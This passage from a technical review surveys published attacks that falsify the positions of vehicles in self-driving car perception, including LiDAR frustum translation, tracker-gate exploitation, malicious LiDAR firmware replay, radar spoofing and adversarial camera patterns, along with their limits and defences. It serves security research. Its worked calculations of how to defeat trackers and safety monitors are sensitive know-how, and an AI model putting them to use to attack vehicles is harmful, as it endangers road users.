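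The table shows the farthest that the same car, at 40 metres, can be moved away from the self-driving car under different rules. The figures are calculated from the geometry above, not measured.

| What the rules allow | IoU of at least 0.9 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Box keeps the car's real size | 2 m | 17 m |
| Box up to 2.6 m wide, standing on a flat road | 4 m | 28 m |
| Box up to 2.6 m wide, road ignored | 21 m | 42 m |
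| Box up to 150 m³, road ignored | 55 m | 88 m |

All of these figures grow in proportion to the starting distance. If the car started at 80 metres, the third rule would allow about 42 metres at an IoU of 0.9.

The result of over 40 metres therefore depends heavily on what else the software checks. A limit on width and a test against the road surface would remove most of the displacement at the 0.9 threshold, though the road test is easiest on a flat road. If the road sloped down by about 4% beyond the real car, the enlarged box at 80 metres would appear to stand on it. At the looser threshold, which is more realistic, even a box of normal size could move 17 metres. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers that distance in about two thirds of a second.

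### Which points the detector follows

The optimisation assumes that the attacker can edit the final boxes directly. An attacker with a laser can only add points and hope the detector draws a box around them. Many of the real car's points may also remain in the data.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested this on seven models using the KITTI recordings: the LiDAR-only detectors PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR, and the fusion models Frustum PointNets, Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD and EPNET. They targeted every vehicle in the validation data except those the model missed without an attack, which would have inflated the results. In over 75 million trials, they added between 2 and 200 false points in the target's frustum, from 10 metres nearer than the target to 30 metres beyond it. They recorded whether the model detected a false object at the chosen position and whether it lost the real one.

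In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points in a random cluster centred 7 metres behind it, and Frustum PointNets drew its 3D box around the false points instead of the real ones. In another example, a car at 16 metres had 492 points, and 65 false points were enough for the same model to detect it at 20, 24 or 27 metres, depending on where the cluster was.

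These displacements succeeded partly because Frustum PointNets uses the camera box to select LiDAR points but doesn't check the finished 3D box against the image. If the box around the false points were the size of a normal car, its IoU with the camera's box, using the geometry above, would be roughly 0.6 for the move from 25 to 32 metres. The moves from 16 metres to 24 and 27 would give about 0.44 and 0.35. A simple check requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 would have accepted the first move and rejected the other two.

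The 2022 publication doesn't explain why the network detected the false car, which had so few points, instead of the real one, which had so many. The occlusion argument of Sun and colleagues explains why the network detects the false car, since a sparse cluster behind a real car looks like a partly hidden vehicle, but not why it stops detecting the real one. Hallyburton and colleagues found the region behind the target, its LiDAR shadow, especially vulnerable, and suggested overfitting or some general weakness of empty space as possible causes.

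### Results across the KITTI trials

For targets between 15 and 40 metres away, attacks could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases with all seven models. The success rate stayed that high up to 60 metres for every model except Frustum-ConvNet, where attacks succeeded somewhat less often beyond 40 metres. Removing the real vehicle was harder. At 35 metres, it was possible for about half of the targets with every model except EPNET.

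In these percentages, a target counted as attackable if at least one tested combination of point count and distance succeeded. The near-100% figure therefore means that almost every car was vulnerable to some combination along its line of sight. An attacker on the road can't try every combination on the same frame and keep the best, so the chance that any single attempt would succeed is lower.

The same applies to the number of points. For each attackable target, Hallyburton and colleagues found the smallest number of points that had worked at any distance. The average of these minimums was below 20 for nearly all models and target distances. Attacks on Frustum PointNets needed noticeably more points at intermediate distances. Two points were sometimes enough at the best position, and the success rate hardly rose beyond about 60 points.

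Attacks generally worked better on targets further away. They failed when the false cluster was very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two into a single box. A merged box might still be displaced by a metre or so, but the trials scored only separate false detections and missed targets, so they don't measure such small shifts.

In the frustum, a random cluster of points worked almost as well as the outline of a partly hidden car, which earlier attacks had copied. The outline did slightly better at medium distances. An attacker can therefore use a less precise laser, one that can produce a rough cluster but can't reproduce the shape of the back of a car.

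The study doesn't report how often its attacks moved an object rather than adding one. It reports false positives and false negatives separately and concentrates on false positives, which were easier to repeat. With Frustum PointNets, the two normally occur together, but in other designs the false car may appear in addition to the real one, so readers can't work out a rate for translation from the headline percentages.

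Hallyburton and colleagues ran a separate, much smaller test on Apollo. They recorded sensor data from a driving simulator, added false points in front of a target car and ran Apollo on the altered recording. Apollo detected the false points as a new, nearby object and braked hard, while its image detector continued to detect the target throughout. The result shows that a frustum attack can affect a complete driving system, but the attack added a new object rather than moving the existing one. The team had also hoped to test points behind the target, but Apollo had very little ability to take evasive action, even when they sent a car straight at it and supplied the car's true position.

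### From simulated points to a real laser

In nearly all of these trials, a program added the false points to recorded data. A real sensor may not keep both the false points and the real ones. If a LiDAR keeps only the strongest return, a false point behind a car can appear only if it replaces the real point in the same direction. That would help the attacker, since the real car would lose points as the false one gained them. But if the sensor keeps only the nearest return, the real car blocks any false points behind it, and the attacker can only place them in front of it.

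Hallyburton and colleagues showed that the basic manipulation works on hardware. They used the VLP-16, an older LiDAR used in most early spoofing research, and put the transmitter behind a parked target car, where it had a clear view of the sensor over the car's roof. By changing the delay, they moved a false cluster away from the target and back again. According to them, Frustum PointNets would have detected the target at the false cluster. They repeated the experiment with a moving target, but the transmitter and the car under attack stayed still in both tests.

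Aiming is easier when the transmitter is in line with the target. On a straight lane, a transmitter on the target, or on a taller vehicle ahead of it, is already on the line of sight. A transmitter at the side of the road would have to hit the sensor at an angle and still create points in the right direction. Hallyburton and colleagues considered five such arrangements. They judged three feasible with the technology of the time and had demonstrated two.

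Aiming has since improved. In the 60 km/h tests, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues kept a laser on a moving car, although they injected a wall and did not try to relocate a vehicle. Timing randomization in newer sensors makes attacks harder, but its effect on a frustum attack is less clear than its effect on an isolated phantom. The timing errors scatter false points along the beam, so the points mostly stay inside the frustum but no longer form a compact cluster. Randomization can scatter points by metres. The clusters in the KITTI trials spread only about 10 centimetres along the line of sight, so those trials can't show whether a detector would still follow such scattered points.

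In the Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), a description of the work for a general audience, Pajic sees little risk that somebody would set up a laser to trick individual cars on a highway. He considers the risk much higher for military vehicles, where one target may be worth the effort. He also considers it much higher if hackers could create the false points in software, which would let them attack many cars at once. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), from Pajic's group, studies this software threat, in which malicious code alters a sensor's output while the attacker has only partial information about the scene. An attacker using such code is much closer than one using a laser to the attacker in the optimisation problem, who can place a box anywhere and choose its size.

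### Newer fusion models

The models in the KITTI trials date from 2017 to 2020, and fusion methods have changed since. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explain that current models mainly combine learned features. Some, such as BEVFusion, align camera and LiDAR features on a shared overhead map of the scene. Others, such as DeepInteraction, use attention, which lets a network learn which parts of one sensor's data to combine with which parts of the other's. Neither design requires exactly one 3D box for each camera box, so the reason translation occurs in Frustum PointNets doesn't necessarily apply to them.

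The dependence on LiDAR for distance does carry over. Cheng and colleagues note that the LiDAR part of a fusion model, used alone, detects 3D objects much better than the camera part. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that fusion methods can fail when the LiDAR malfunctions, and describes this as a fundamental flaw. A model that fails when LiDAR data is missing seems unlikely to reject false LiDAR data based on a camera's rough distance estimate. This is an inference, since the finding concerns malfunctions rather than well-placed clusters of false points.

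Single-sensor attacks on newer fusion models have mostly aimed to hide objects. Cheng and colleagues used printed patches in the camera's view to attack six of these models, lowering the average detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) made cars undetectable to a fusion model by adding LiDAR points above their roofs. It used the model's gradients to choose the positions of the points, so the attacker needs far more knowledge than a frustum attack requires. Both results show that leaving one sensor untouched doesn't guarantee a correct detection, but neither attack gives the missing object a false position.

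*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison. It added phantom vehicles to the Waymo recordings and tested nine detectors, including the camera-LiDAR model LoGoNet. The phantoms used 100 to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles and were 15 to 20 metres ahead, either at their closest point or throughout the attack. An injection counted as successful if a detected box overlapped the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7.

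| Detector | Sensors | Phantom moves with the car | Phantom stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGoNet | Camera and LiDAR | 11–13% | 20–37% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 10–12% | 16–32% |
| DSVT | LiDAR | 12–28% | 18–37% |

LoGoNet accepted the phantoms about as often as LiDAR-only detectors did, even though the attack left the camera images unchanged, so the camera seems to have given it little protection. Frustum PointNets, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD did better in the earlier tests, where they mostly rejected isolated false cars. The datasets, phantoms and scoring all differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. If a model accepts a vehicle that the camera doesn't show, an attacker has less need to hide it in a real vehicle's frustum.

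Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept objects in physically implausible positions because of a common training technique, in which developers copy a vehicle's LiDAR points from one scene and paste them into another. This gives the network more examples, but the pasted vehicle may stand where a real one would be partly or wholly hidden. A detector trained on such scenes is unlikely to learn to reject an object because of its position alone, which would also matter for a frustum attack.

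But their benchmark doesn't test one. It places phantoms without regard to the frustums of real vehicles, and it discards any false point behind all the real returns in its direction. This rule excludes most of the shadow region where Hallyburton and colleagues had their greatest success. None of these experiments on newer models moves a real car along the camera's line of sight and records where the model then detects it, so the evidence for translation still comes mainly from Frustum PointNets and the geometry of a single image.

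## From false positions to false tracks and unsafe driving

Trackers routinely handle detector errors that last a single frame, such as placing the van at 35 metres and then back at 20 metres in the next frame. A tracker starts a track only after several detections and keeps it through short gaps, so an attack has to last long enough to start a false track and end the real one to affect the car's driving.

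In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated how reliably an attack must hide an object from a camera before a tracker drops it. With the settings recommended for 30 frames a second, a tracker starts a track after 6 frames and ends one only after 60 frames without a match. An attacker therefore has to hide the object in all 60 frames. An attack with an independent 98% chance of success on each frame would do this only about 30% of the time, since $0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$. No attack on detectors at the time reached 98%.

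But a tracker with a long memory also keeps errors for longer. If an attacker gives a track a false speed, the tracker can keep extrapolating the track from that speed for up to 2 seconds after the attack ends. A displaced detection that the tracker accepts can therefore do more damage than a missing one. In Jia and colleagues' camera tests, the attack needed displaced detections in two or three frames on average.

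### How far the gate lets an object move

Whether the tracker accepts a detection depends on the gate, which limits the Mahalanobis distance. With $z$ for the innovation, the gap between a detection and its predicted position, the test on the squared distance is

$$g = z^{T} S^{-1} z \le \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from the chi-square distribution, which gives the values of $g$ to expect from ordinary errors.

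For a single dimension, the distance along the road, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, $g = z^2/0.25$. A gate that passes 99% of genuine detections has $\tau = 6.63$, so it accepts errors up to $0.5\sqrt{6.63} \approx 1.3$ metres. At 5 frames a second, an attacker could shift the detected position by about 6.4 metres per second, even if the filter never adapted its estimate of the object's velocity.

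In three dimensions, the gate's 99% threshold rises to 11.34 because it has to allow for errors in all three coordinates at once. A frustum attack moves the object along only one line, so the whole allowance is available for that one shift. With the same standard deviation in each direction, the gate would accept a shift of 1.7 metres.

The filter's adaptation helps the attacker because each accepted detection changes the estimated velocity, which moves the next prediction further from the truth. For example, a filter might correct its position by half of each innovation (the difference between the detected and predicted positions) and its velocity by a fifth of the speed that the innovation implies. If every innovation is 1.3 metres, the track is 5.8 metres from the real object after five frames and has a false speed of 6.4 metres per second. After ten frames, or 2 seconds, it is 18 metres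 away and the false speed is 12.9 metres per second. The gate would have rejected a single jump of 18 metres, but it accepts each of these smaller steps.

This calculation gives an upper limit for such a filter. Real detections are noisy, so some of those shifted to the edge of the gate would fall outside it, and an acceleration of 6.4 metres per second squared would look suspicious for a car already travelling fast. Shifts a third as large would still move the track 6 metres in 2 seconds, with an acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, which is normal in everyday driving.

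Rejecting a detection can leave a track without an update for that frame. The track's uncertainty then grows and its gate widens, so a later false detection is more likely to pass.

### Two false tracks and an emergency stop

Hallyburton and colleagues tested gradual shifts in two case studies with Frustum PointNets and a Kalman filter that tracked position, velocity and acceleration. They didn't force the detector to report the false points or the tracker to accept the resulting boxes.

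In the first case, the self-driving car and a target vehicle 35 metres away were initially stationary at a large intersection. Over 2 seconds, the attack placed ten successive clusters of 65 points behind the target, so that a vehicle seemed to be accelerating towards the self-driving car. The detector reported eight of the ten as vehicles, and the gate accepted all eight. Extrapolating the resulting track predicted a collision in just over 1 second.

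The second case used motorway traffic at about 25 metres per second. The self-driving car already had a precise track of the vehicle ahead, which makes a sudden displacement easier to reject. Five frames of 60 false points, spread over 1 second and placed progressively further away, were enough to make that vehicle seem to pull away at an increasing rate, although both vehicles were travelling at the same speed. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, would then accelerate towards the real vehicle.

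The two cases show that the one-dimensional calculation describes a real weakness, since an attacker can build a dangerous track from detections that each look acceptable. But both cases end with a predicted path, and no planner or cruise controller acted on the false tracks. Two chosen scenes also can't show how often such an attack would work.

In the Apollo emergency stop described earlier, the attack also affected the car's braking. Hallyburton and colleagues had no clear way to alter sensor data during a drive, so they took the commands Apollo produced from the altered recording and replayed them in the simulator. The commands matched those of the original drive until the false object appeared, when the car braked and stopped in its lane. The replay is a fair substitute for a live test up to that moment, but afterward the recorded sensor data no longer matched the car's motion, so the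 test can't show whether Apollo would have recovered.

### Malicious code inside the LiDAR

*Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks by malicious code in the LiDAR's firmware or driver, which could arrive through a compromised update or the supply chain. An attacker who controls the sensor's software this way doesn't have to keep a laser aimed for several seconds.

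The code has access only to raw LiDAR data. It has information about the data format and basic facts about the sensor, but not about the car's other sensors, its software or what its cameras record. It must also keep the data looking valid, with a plausible number of points and regular timestamps.

The format fixes the direction of every measurement, so the attacker can change a point's distance but can't move it sideways. This barely restricts a frustum attack, which moves points along their beams.

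To move a particular vehicle, the code first has to find it. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this with a fairly lightweight detector, and only 57% of its detections were real objects. The simulated attacker still chose a real object in at least 90% of cases by waiting for a target it had detected steadily. However, the researchers acknowledge that a sensor may lack the computing power to run a neural network.

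Reverse replay avoids this problem because it requires no understanding of the scene. The code stores recent LiDAR frames and sends them to the car in reverse order. Since the sequence starts with the current frame, objects don't suddenly change position at first. Other vehicles appear to travel back along their earlier paths. On a fairly straight road, these paths overlap with the vehicles' real positions in the camera image, so fusion software may keep pairing the old LiDAR boxes with the new camera boxes.

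Zhang, Luo and colleagues found a related weakness in BEVFusion, one of the newer models that merge learned features. When they delayed its LiDAR data by 1 second in an example from nuScenes, the model put some objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. The demonstration used recorded data, but it suggests that outdated LiDAR data can cause errors even in a model that doesn't match boxes.

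### What counts as an effective attack

Hallyburton and colleagues require that an attack change what the car detects, that the change persist in the tracks, and that the false tracks affect safety. At each stage, they compare the attacked drive with the same drive without an attack, so they don't count the detector's ordinary mistakes as effects of the attack.

The third condition uses the definition of safety from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a model from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. No car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, since another car might drive into it. RSS therefore defines safety as exercising reasonable care, which it sets out in five "common sense" rules.

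For one car following another, the rule sets a minimum gap:

$$d = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines $v_r$ and $v_f$ as the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ as the response time and $a_{\max}$ as the maximum acceleration. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes at the comfortable rate $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at the emergency rate $b_{\max}$.

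Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 and 8. The minimum gap is about 58 metres, so a real gap of 50 metres is unsafe. With the five-frame shift calculated above, the front car appears 5.8 metres further away and 6.4 metres per second faster. The apparent gap grows to about 56 metres while the required gap falls to about 35, so the unsafe gap appears comfortably safe. The false speed matters much more here than the false position because it reduces the required gap by about 23 metres.

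The same problem affects any safety monitor that relies on these tracks. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes a design that switches from the main driving software to a safer controller whenever the RSS condition fails. The guarantee assumes the positions and speeds are correct. An attack can therefore prevent a necessary switch by shifting an object's detected position away from the car, or cause an unnecessary switch by shifting it closer.

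### From detections to danger in 171 scenes

Hallyburton and colleagues tested five attacks on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table shows their results against ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion, which used the EagerMOT tracker to combine the outputs of a LiDAR detector and an image detector. The first two columns of results give the average increase per frame. Each cell lists the KITTI result first.

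| Attack | Extra false detections | Extra false tracks | Scenes with added false danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum translation | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.84 / 0.33 | 60% / 57% |
| False positive | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 56% / 36% |
| Forward replay | 1.44 / 0.67 | 2.04 / 0.38 | 44% / 31% |
| Reverse replay | 1.37 / 0.59 | 2.22 / 0.27 | 44% / 23% |
| Object removal | −0.02 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.21 | 5% / 14% |

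The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence so far that translation gets through fusion more easily than injection does. Injecting plain false positives added half as many false tracks as false detections on KITTI, and less than a third as many on nuScenes. Fusion gave little such protection against translation. On KITTI, false tracks outnumbered false detections, probably because a track can continue after the detections that created it stop.

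In their text, Hallyburton and colleagues report success rates of nearly 60% for frustum translation, about 40% for false positives and nearly 50% for reverse replay. The first two figures fit the combined results from both datasets, but the third fits only the results from KITTI, where the rate was 44%. Over all 171 scenes, reverse replay succeeded about 27% of the time.

Reverse replay did no better than forward replay, which is surprising because reversing the frames was meant to avoid the jump back to older data at the start of a forward replay. Both kinds of replay created many more false tracks on KITTI than translation did, but fewer dangerous scenes. A replayed vehicle follows its old path, which may not go near the self-driving car, whereas translation can bring a vehicle straight towards it.

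These percentages are the share of scenes in which the attack added at least one frame where the car wrongly judged itself to be in danger. They are not crash rates, since a planner might ignore an error lasting only one frame. More importantly, the measure left out unsafe situations that looked safe, which are the main danger when an attacker moves a vehicle further away or removes it. Object removal therefore scores only 5% on KITTI even though it hides real vehicles.

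Hallyburton and colleagues say that the fusion system they attacked was poorly tuned, so it already had an unacceptably high rate of false tracks without an attack. Two modified fusion designs in the same study resisted the attacks better.

Two of the attacks were also run on Apollo 7.0 in a driving simulator, with the LiDAR data changed while Apollo was driving. With camera-LiDAR fusion, a false positive caused emergency braking, and reverse replay caused a collision with a stopped car. These live tests are stronger evidence of harm than the earlier replayed stop, but neither used frustum translation. None of the tests infected a real LiDAR, since suitable sensors cost $30,000 or more. The evidence that translating a vehicle can cause a collision is therefore still limited to tracks and predictions.

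### How often research reaches the driving level

Most research on sensor attacks does not follow their effects through to false tracks and unsafe driving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. They list 59 attacks on object detection or localization, of which researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used datasets or simulations, and only some included physical tests.

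An attack that fools a detector can still fail to cause unsafe driving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that an object usually has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking or a collision, but convincing LiDAR points are hardest to produce at close range. The error also has to persist. In one earlier study they cite, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

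Tracking and prediction can help an attacker with the first problem. A false vehicle at medium range may not require braking by itself, but if its track heads towards the car, the prediction software can forecast that it will be in the car's path a few seconds later. The false vehicle at the intersection worked this way. Small errors can have a similar effect. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre in a recorded scene, the prediction software wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

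The effect of a false track depends on details that simplified test systems often leave out. Apollo smooths trajectories before predicting them and may make no prediction for objects that are moving too slowly. It uses the neural network that earlier researchers attacked only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes, so a small sideways error may have little effect on its forecast. But a frustum attack on a vehicle straight ahead produces a false change of speed along the lane, which would still be consistent with the lane markings.

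## Moving objects in radar and camera data

A tracker that uses LiDAR calculates an object's speed from a series of positions, so an attacker who gradually shifts those positions also creates a false speed. Radar measures speed within a single frame, so genuine radar data could expose the mismatch. But attackers can also falsify radar data and bias the positions that software estimates from camera images.

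### How radar measures distance and speed

The most common automotive radar, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, sends a rapid series of chirps in each frame, typically 256. The frequency of each chirp rises at a constant rate, the slope $S$. The beat frequency $f_b$, the difference between the outgoing chirp and its echo, is therefore proportional to the echo's delay and gives the distance:

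$$d = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}.$$

With a slope of 50 MHz per microsecond, a van at 20 metres produces a beat frequency of about 6.7 MHz.

Speed comes from comparing successive chirps. If the van is approaching at speed $v$, it moves slightly during the time $T$ from one chirp to the next, and the phase of its echo changes by

$$\phi = \frac{4\pi v T}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, 3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz. At 10 metres per second, the van moves only 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds, but this changes the phase by 37 degrees.

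The software then sorts the echoes into a grid of distances and speeds. To find objects, it compares the signal strength in each cell with the average of the cells around it and reports the cells where the signal is much stronger. This method, constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, raises the threshold in cluttered parts of the grid so that clutter doesn't produce many false objects.

### Adding, masking and moving an echo

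A transmitter that copies the radar's chirps can create a false echo. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a single rogue radar to falsify distance and speed together. The delay of the copied chirps sets the apparent distance, and the change in phase from chirp to chirp sets the apparent speed. An extra delay of 100 nanoseconds moves the apparent object 15 metres further away.

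Masking exploits the adaptive threshold. If an attacker adds clutter around the van's cell in the grid, the average there rises, which raises the threshold above the van's echo. The echo still reaches the radar, but the software doesn't report the van.

In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) presented a translation attack that masks a real vehicle and adds an echo at another distance and speed. They describe their removal attack as the first on automotive radar, but *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) had already presented a way to remove physical objects with noise, using real automotive radars at 76 to 78 GHz.

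In much of the earlier work, including *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attacker knew the radar's settings in advance. The MadRadar attacker instead listens to the radar and estimates the slope of its chirps, the time between them and the length of each frame. The frame length lets the attacker predict when the next frame will start. A transmitter that repeats each chirp on receiving it can only create an object at its own distance or beyond. To create a nearer one, the attacker has to use the prediction to transmit before the chirp arrives, and a timing error of 20 nanoseconds misplaces the object by 3 metres.

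### MadRadar in simulation and on hardware

The simulations used 77 GHz radars with realistic settings. In the two configurations tested for accuracy, over 90% of attack frames succeeded. In 90% of those, the false object was within 1.3 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended values.

Real vehicles were harder to hide at close range. With the attacker 75 metres from the radar, detection fell steeply only for vehicles more than about 25 metres away, because the echoes from nearer vehicles were stronger than the attack signal. A vehicle just ahead is therefore the hardest to move, and that is where an error is most urgent.

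The hardware tests are less representative of a car's radar. Hunt and colleagues couldn't afford 77 GHz equipment, so they built both the attacker and the victim radar from software-defined radios operating at 1.5 GHz. This radar could separate objects only if they were at least 6 metres apart, compared with 5 centimetres for the finest simulated radar. In 90 of 100 trials, the false object was within 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second of the intended values. The distance error is large, but slightly smaller than a simulation of the same hardware had predicted, which gives some support to the 77 GHz simulations.

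In one outdoor test, a car drove away from a stationary radar at 9 metres per second. Once the attack began, the radar lost the car and instead detected one approaching at 10 metres per second. In another test, the attacker's transmitter was in the boot of a car pulling away from the victim's car. The victim's radar lost this car and instead detected one approaching from 100 metres away. These tests demonstrate translation on a working radar, but the team processed its signals afterwards and no driving software responded to them.

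Other researchers have deceived commercial automotive radars with mmSpoof, a device that alters and reflects the radar's own signal. It worked at over 100 metres, according to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). This suggests that the 1.5 GHz limit is due more to cost than to a fundamental barrier, although mmSpoof adds false objects and doesn't mask real ones.

MadRadar doesn't falsify bearing, so the transmitter must lie in the direction where the false object should appear. A transmitter inside the target vehicle can therefore shift the vehicle's apparent position along the radar's line of sight, much as a LiDAR frustum attack shifts an object along the camera's. The camera image would still match the false object's direction. Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, simulated an attack that also chooses the angle, with an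 average error of 2.67 degrees. At 50 metres, that error would shift the object 2.3 metres sideways, which could put it in the wrong lane.

### Detecting false echoes

A radar can make its timing harder to predict by randomly varying the start of each frame. When Hunt and colleagues did this with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond (equivalent to 150 metres of range), the false object no longer appeared where they intended. But when the attacker detected the randomization and switched to generating clutter covering about 1,000 metres of range, the radar failed to detect the real vehicle.

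Randomization therefore turned a translation into a removal. This helps the defender because no false object takes the vehicle's place and the wide clutter should be easier to notice. But clutter alone doesn't prove an attack. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, simulated traffic in which every vehicle had radar and found that ordinary interference created a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic.

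Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, changed the radar's chirps so that echoes altered by an attacker leave a different pattern from normal ones. In field tests with 77 GHz radars, their system reliably detected fake objects in distance and speed. Their prototype attack devices altered and reflected the radar's signal, whereas MadRadar transmits its own chirps, so the result may not apply to MadRadar. Even if it does, detecting the false echo would not recover the masked vehicle. *AttackDeceiver* proposes another waveform, aimed at attackers who adapt to the defence.

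### How cameras judge distance

A single image gives an object's direction, so software has to estimate its distance from other cues. One is apparent size. If a vehicle of height $H$ covers $h$ pixels, then

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}.$$

When a camera system estimates distance from a vehicle's apparent height, anything that makes a vehicle 40 metres away look 10% taller makes it seem about 36 metres away. The system can also use context, such as how low in the image the wheels meet the road, but this gives the wrong distance if the road slopes unexpectedly.

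Stereo vision uses two cameras a known distance $B$ apart. The same point appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the difference in pixels is called the disparity $\delta$. The point's depth is $Z = fB/\delta$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. This method doesn't require knowing the vehicle's size, but it becomes imprecise at long range. With $f$ equal to 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a point at 50 metres has a disparity of 10 pixels. An error of one pixel would put it at about 45 or 56 metres.

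Current camera-based detectors learn such cues from examples instead of applying these formulas. An attacker can therefore use a pattern to change the network's estimate and shift the box, even if the vehicle's outline stays the same.

Adding radar doesn't necessarily correct camera errors. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion models on nuScenes, falsifying one sensor's data at a time. One attack simulated an extra lens in front of the camera that magnified or shrank part of the image. At its strongest, this attack cut the detection scores of the two object detectors by 23% and 26%, while 200% errors in radar distance cut them by only 8% and 4%.

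Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. Many models first find objects in the image, then keep only the radar points that fit those objects. This discards large radar errors, but it also limits how much genuine radar data can correct a false camera estimate. In one depth-estimation model, the lens attack almost quadrupled the average error even though the radar data were untouched.

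These results are less informative about translation. The smallest radar error tested was 50%, or 10 metres for a vehicle at 20 metres, which a model can easily reject as a poor fit. A model might accept a consistent shift of 2 or 3 metres more often. The lens results don't separate the effect of false size from that of general distortion.

### A fixed pattern that creates false motion

Early attacks on camera-based tracking moved an object's box within the image. For example, a 2019 attack by Jia and colleagues used a few displaced detections to give a track a false speed. Ju, Zhang and colleagues write in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) that later attacks of this kind also mainly targeted 2D boxes and relied on patterns that change during the attack, such as projected light.

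One attack uses a fixed pattern on the body of a vehicle. As another car drives past, its cameras record the pattern from a changing angle, and its detector places the vehicle's 3D box further from the true position in each frame. The tracker then estimates that the vehicle is drifting into the passing car's path, and the passing car may brake or abandon an attempt to overtake.

To design the pattern, Ju and colleagues selected sequences of three frames in which the viewing angle changed enough. They searched for the direction and step size of false movement that would disrupt the car's planning most, then optimised the pattern to maximise

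$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}(d_{k+1}-d_k-s)^2.$$

Here $d_k$ is the displacement of the box in frame $k$ and $s$ is the intended step. The first sum rewards large displacements, and the second penalises uneven steps. Other terms keep the box's size, heading and confidence close to normal and limit the pattern to printable colours.

Ju and colleagues rendered the patterns onto vehicles in nuScenes recordings and tested three camera-based detectors with two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. In scenes not used to design the pattern, the average displacements were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. Steps this small would pass the gate calculated earlier, which accepts errors of up to 1.3 metres for a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the final displacement of 0.52 metres moved a car 1.8 metres wide directly sideways, the IoU would be about 0.55, so the box would still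 count as correct at a common scoring threshold of 0.5.

Half a metre of false movement matters because the prediction software projects it forward. If the frames are half a second apart, the usual interval between labelled nuScenes frames, the false drift is about 0.4 metres per second, which adds up to metres over several seconds. The attack shifted the predicted paths by about 3 metres on average.

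The rate of hard braking depended on both the size of the steps and their regularity. When Ju and colleagues removed the term for even steps, the final displacement against one detector fell only from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but the hard-braking rate fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65% to 41.7% with the other. When they removed the term that rewarded displacement, the box moved only 0.12 metres and the hard-braking rate fell further, to 15.8% and 23.3%. The remaining braking may come from planners that react to very small errors.

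The headline success rate of 87.5% comes from eight scenes with vans, which Ju and colleagues used both to design and to test the pattern. In unseen scenes, the car braked at 3 metres per second squared or more in 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the detector, type of vehicle and software. These are better estimates for an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector but can't choose the exact scene. A pattern designed for one detector moved the box by at most 0.13 metres when tested on another.

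The study shows that a small, steady translation can cause unnecessary braking in recorded scenes when the detectors use only cameras. The tests didn't include a real painted vehicle, and they don't show that such a pattern would work against a car that also uses LiDAR.

### Changing the road instead of the traffic

A planner also needs to know where the road is. Wang and colleagues used a method called MIRAGE to find shadows and wet surfaces that mislead road-mapping software. MIRAGE encodes a real scene as a set of numbers in an image-generating model, changes those numbers slightly, and generates new images. A map of the true road layout constrains the generator, and a comparison with text such as "a wet road surface" steers the search towards plausible changes. The search requires full knowledge of the mapping network.

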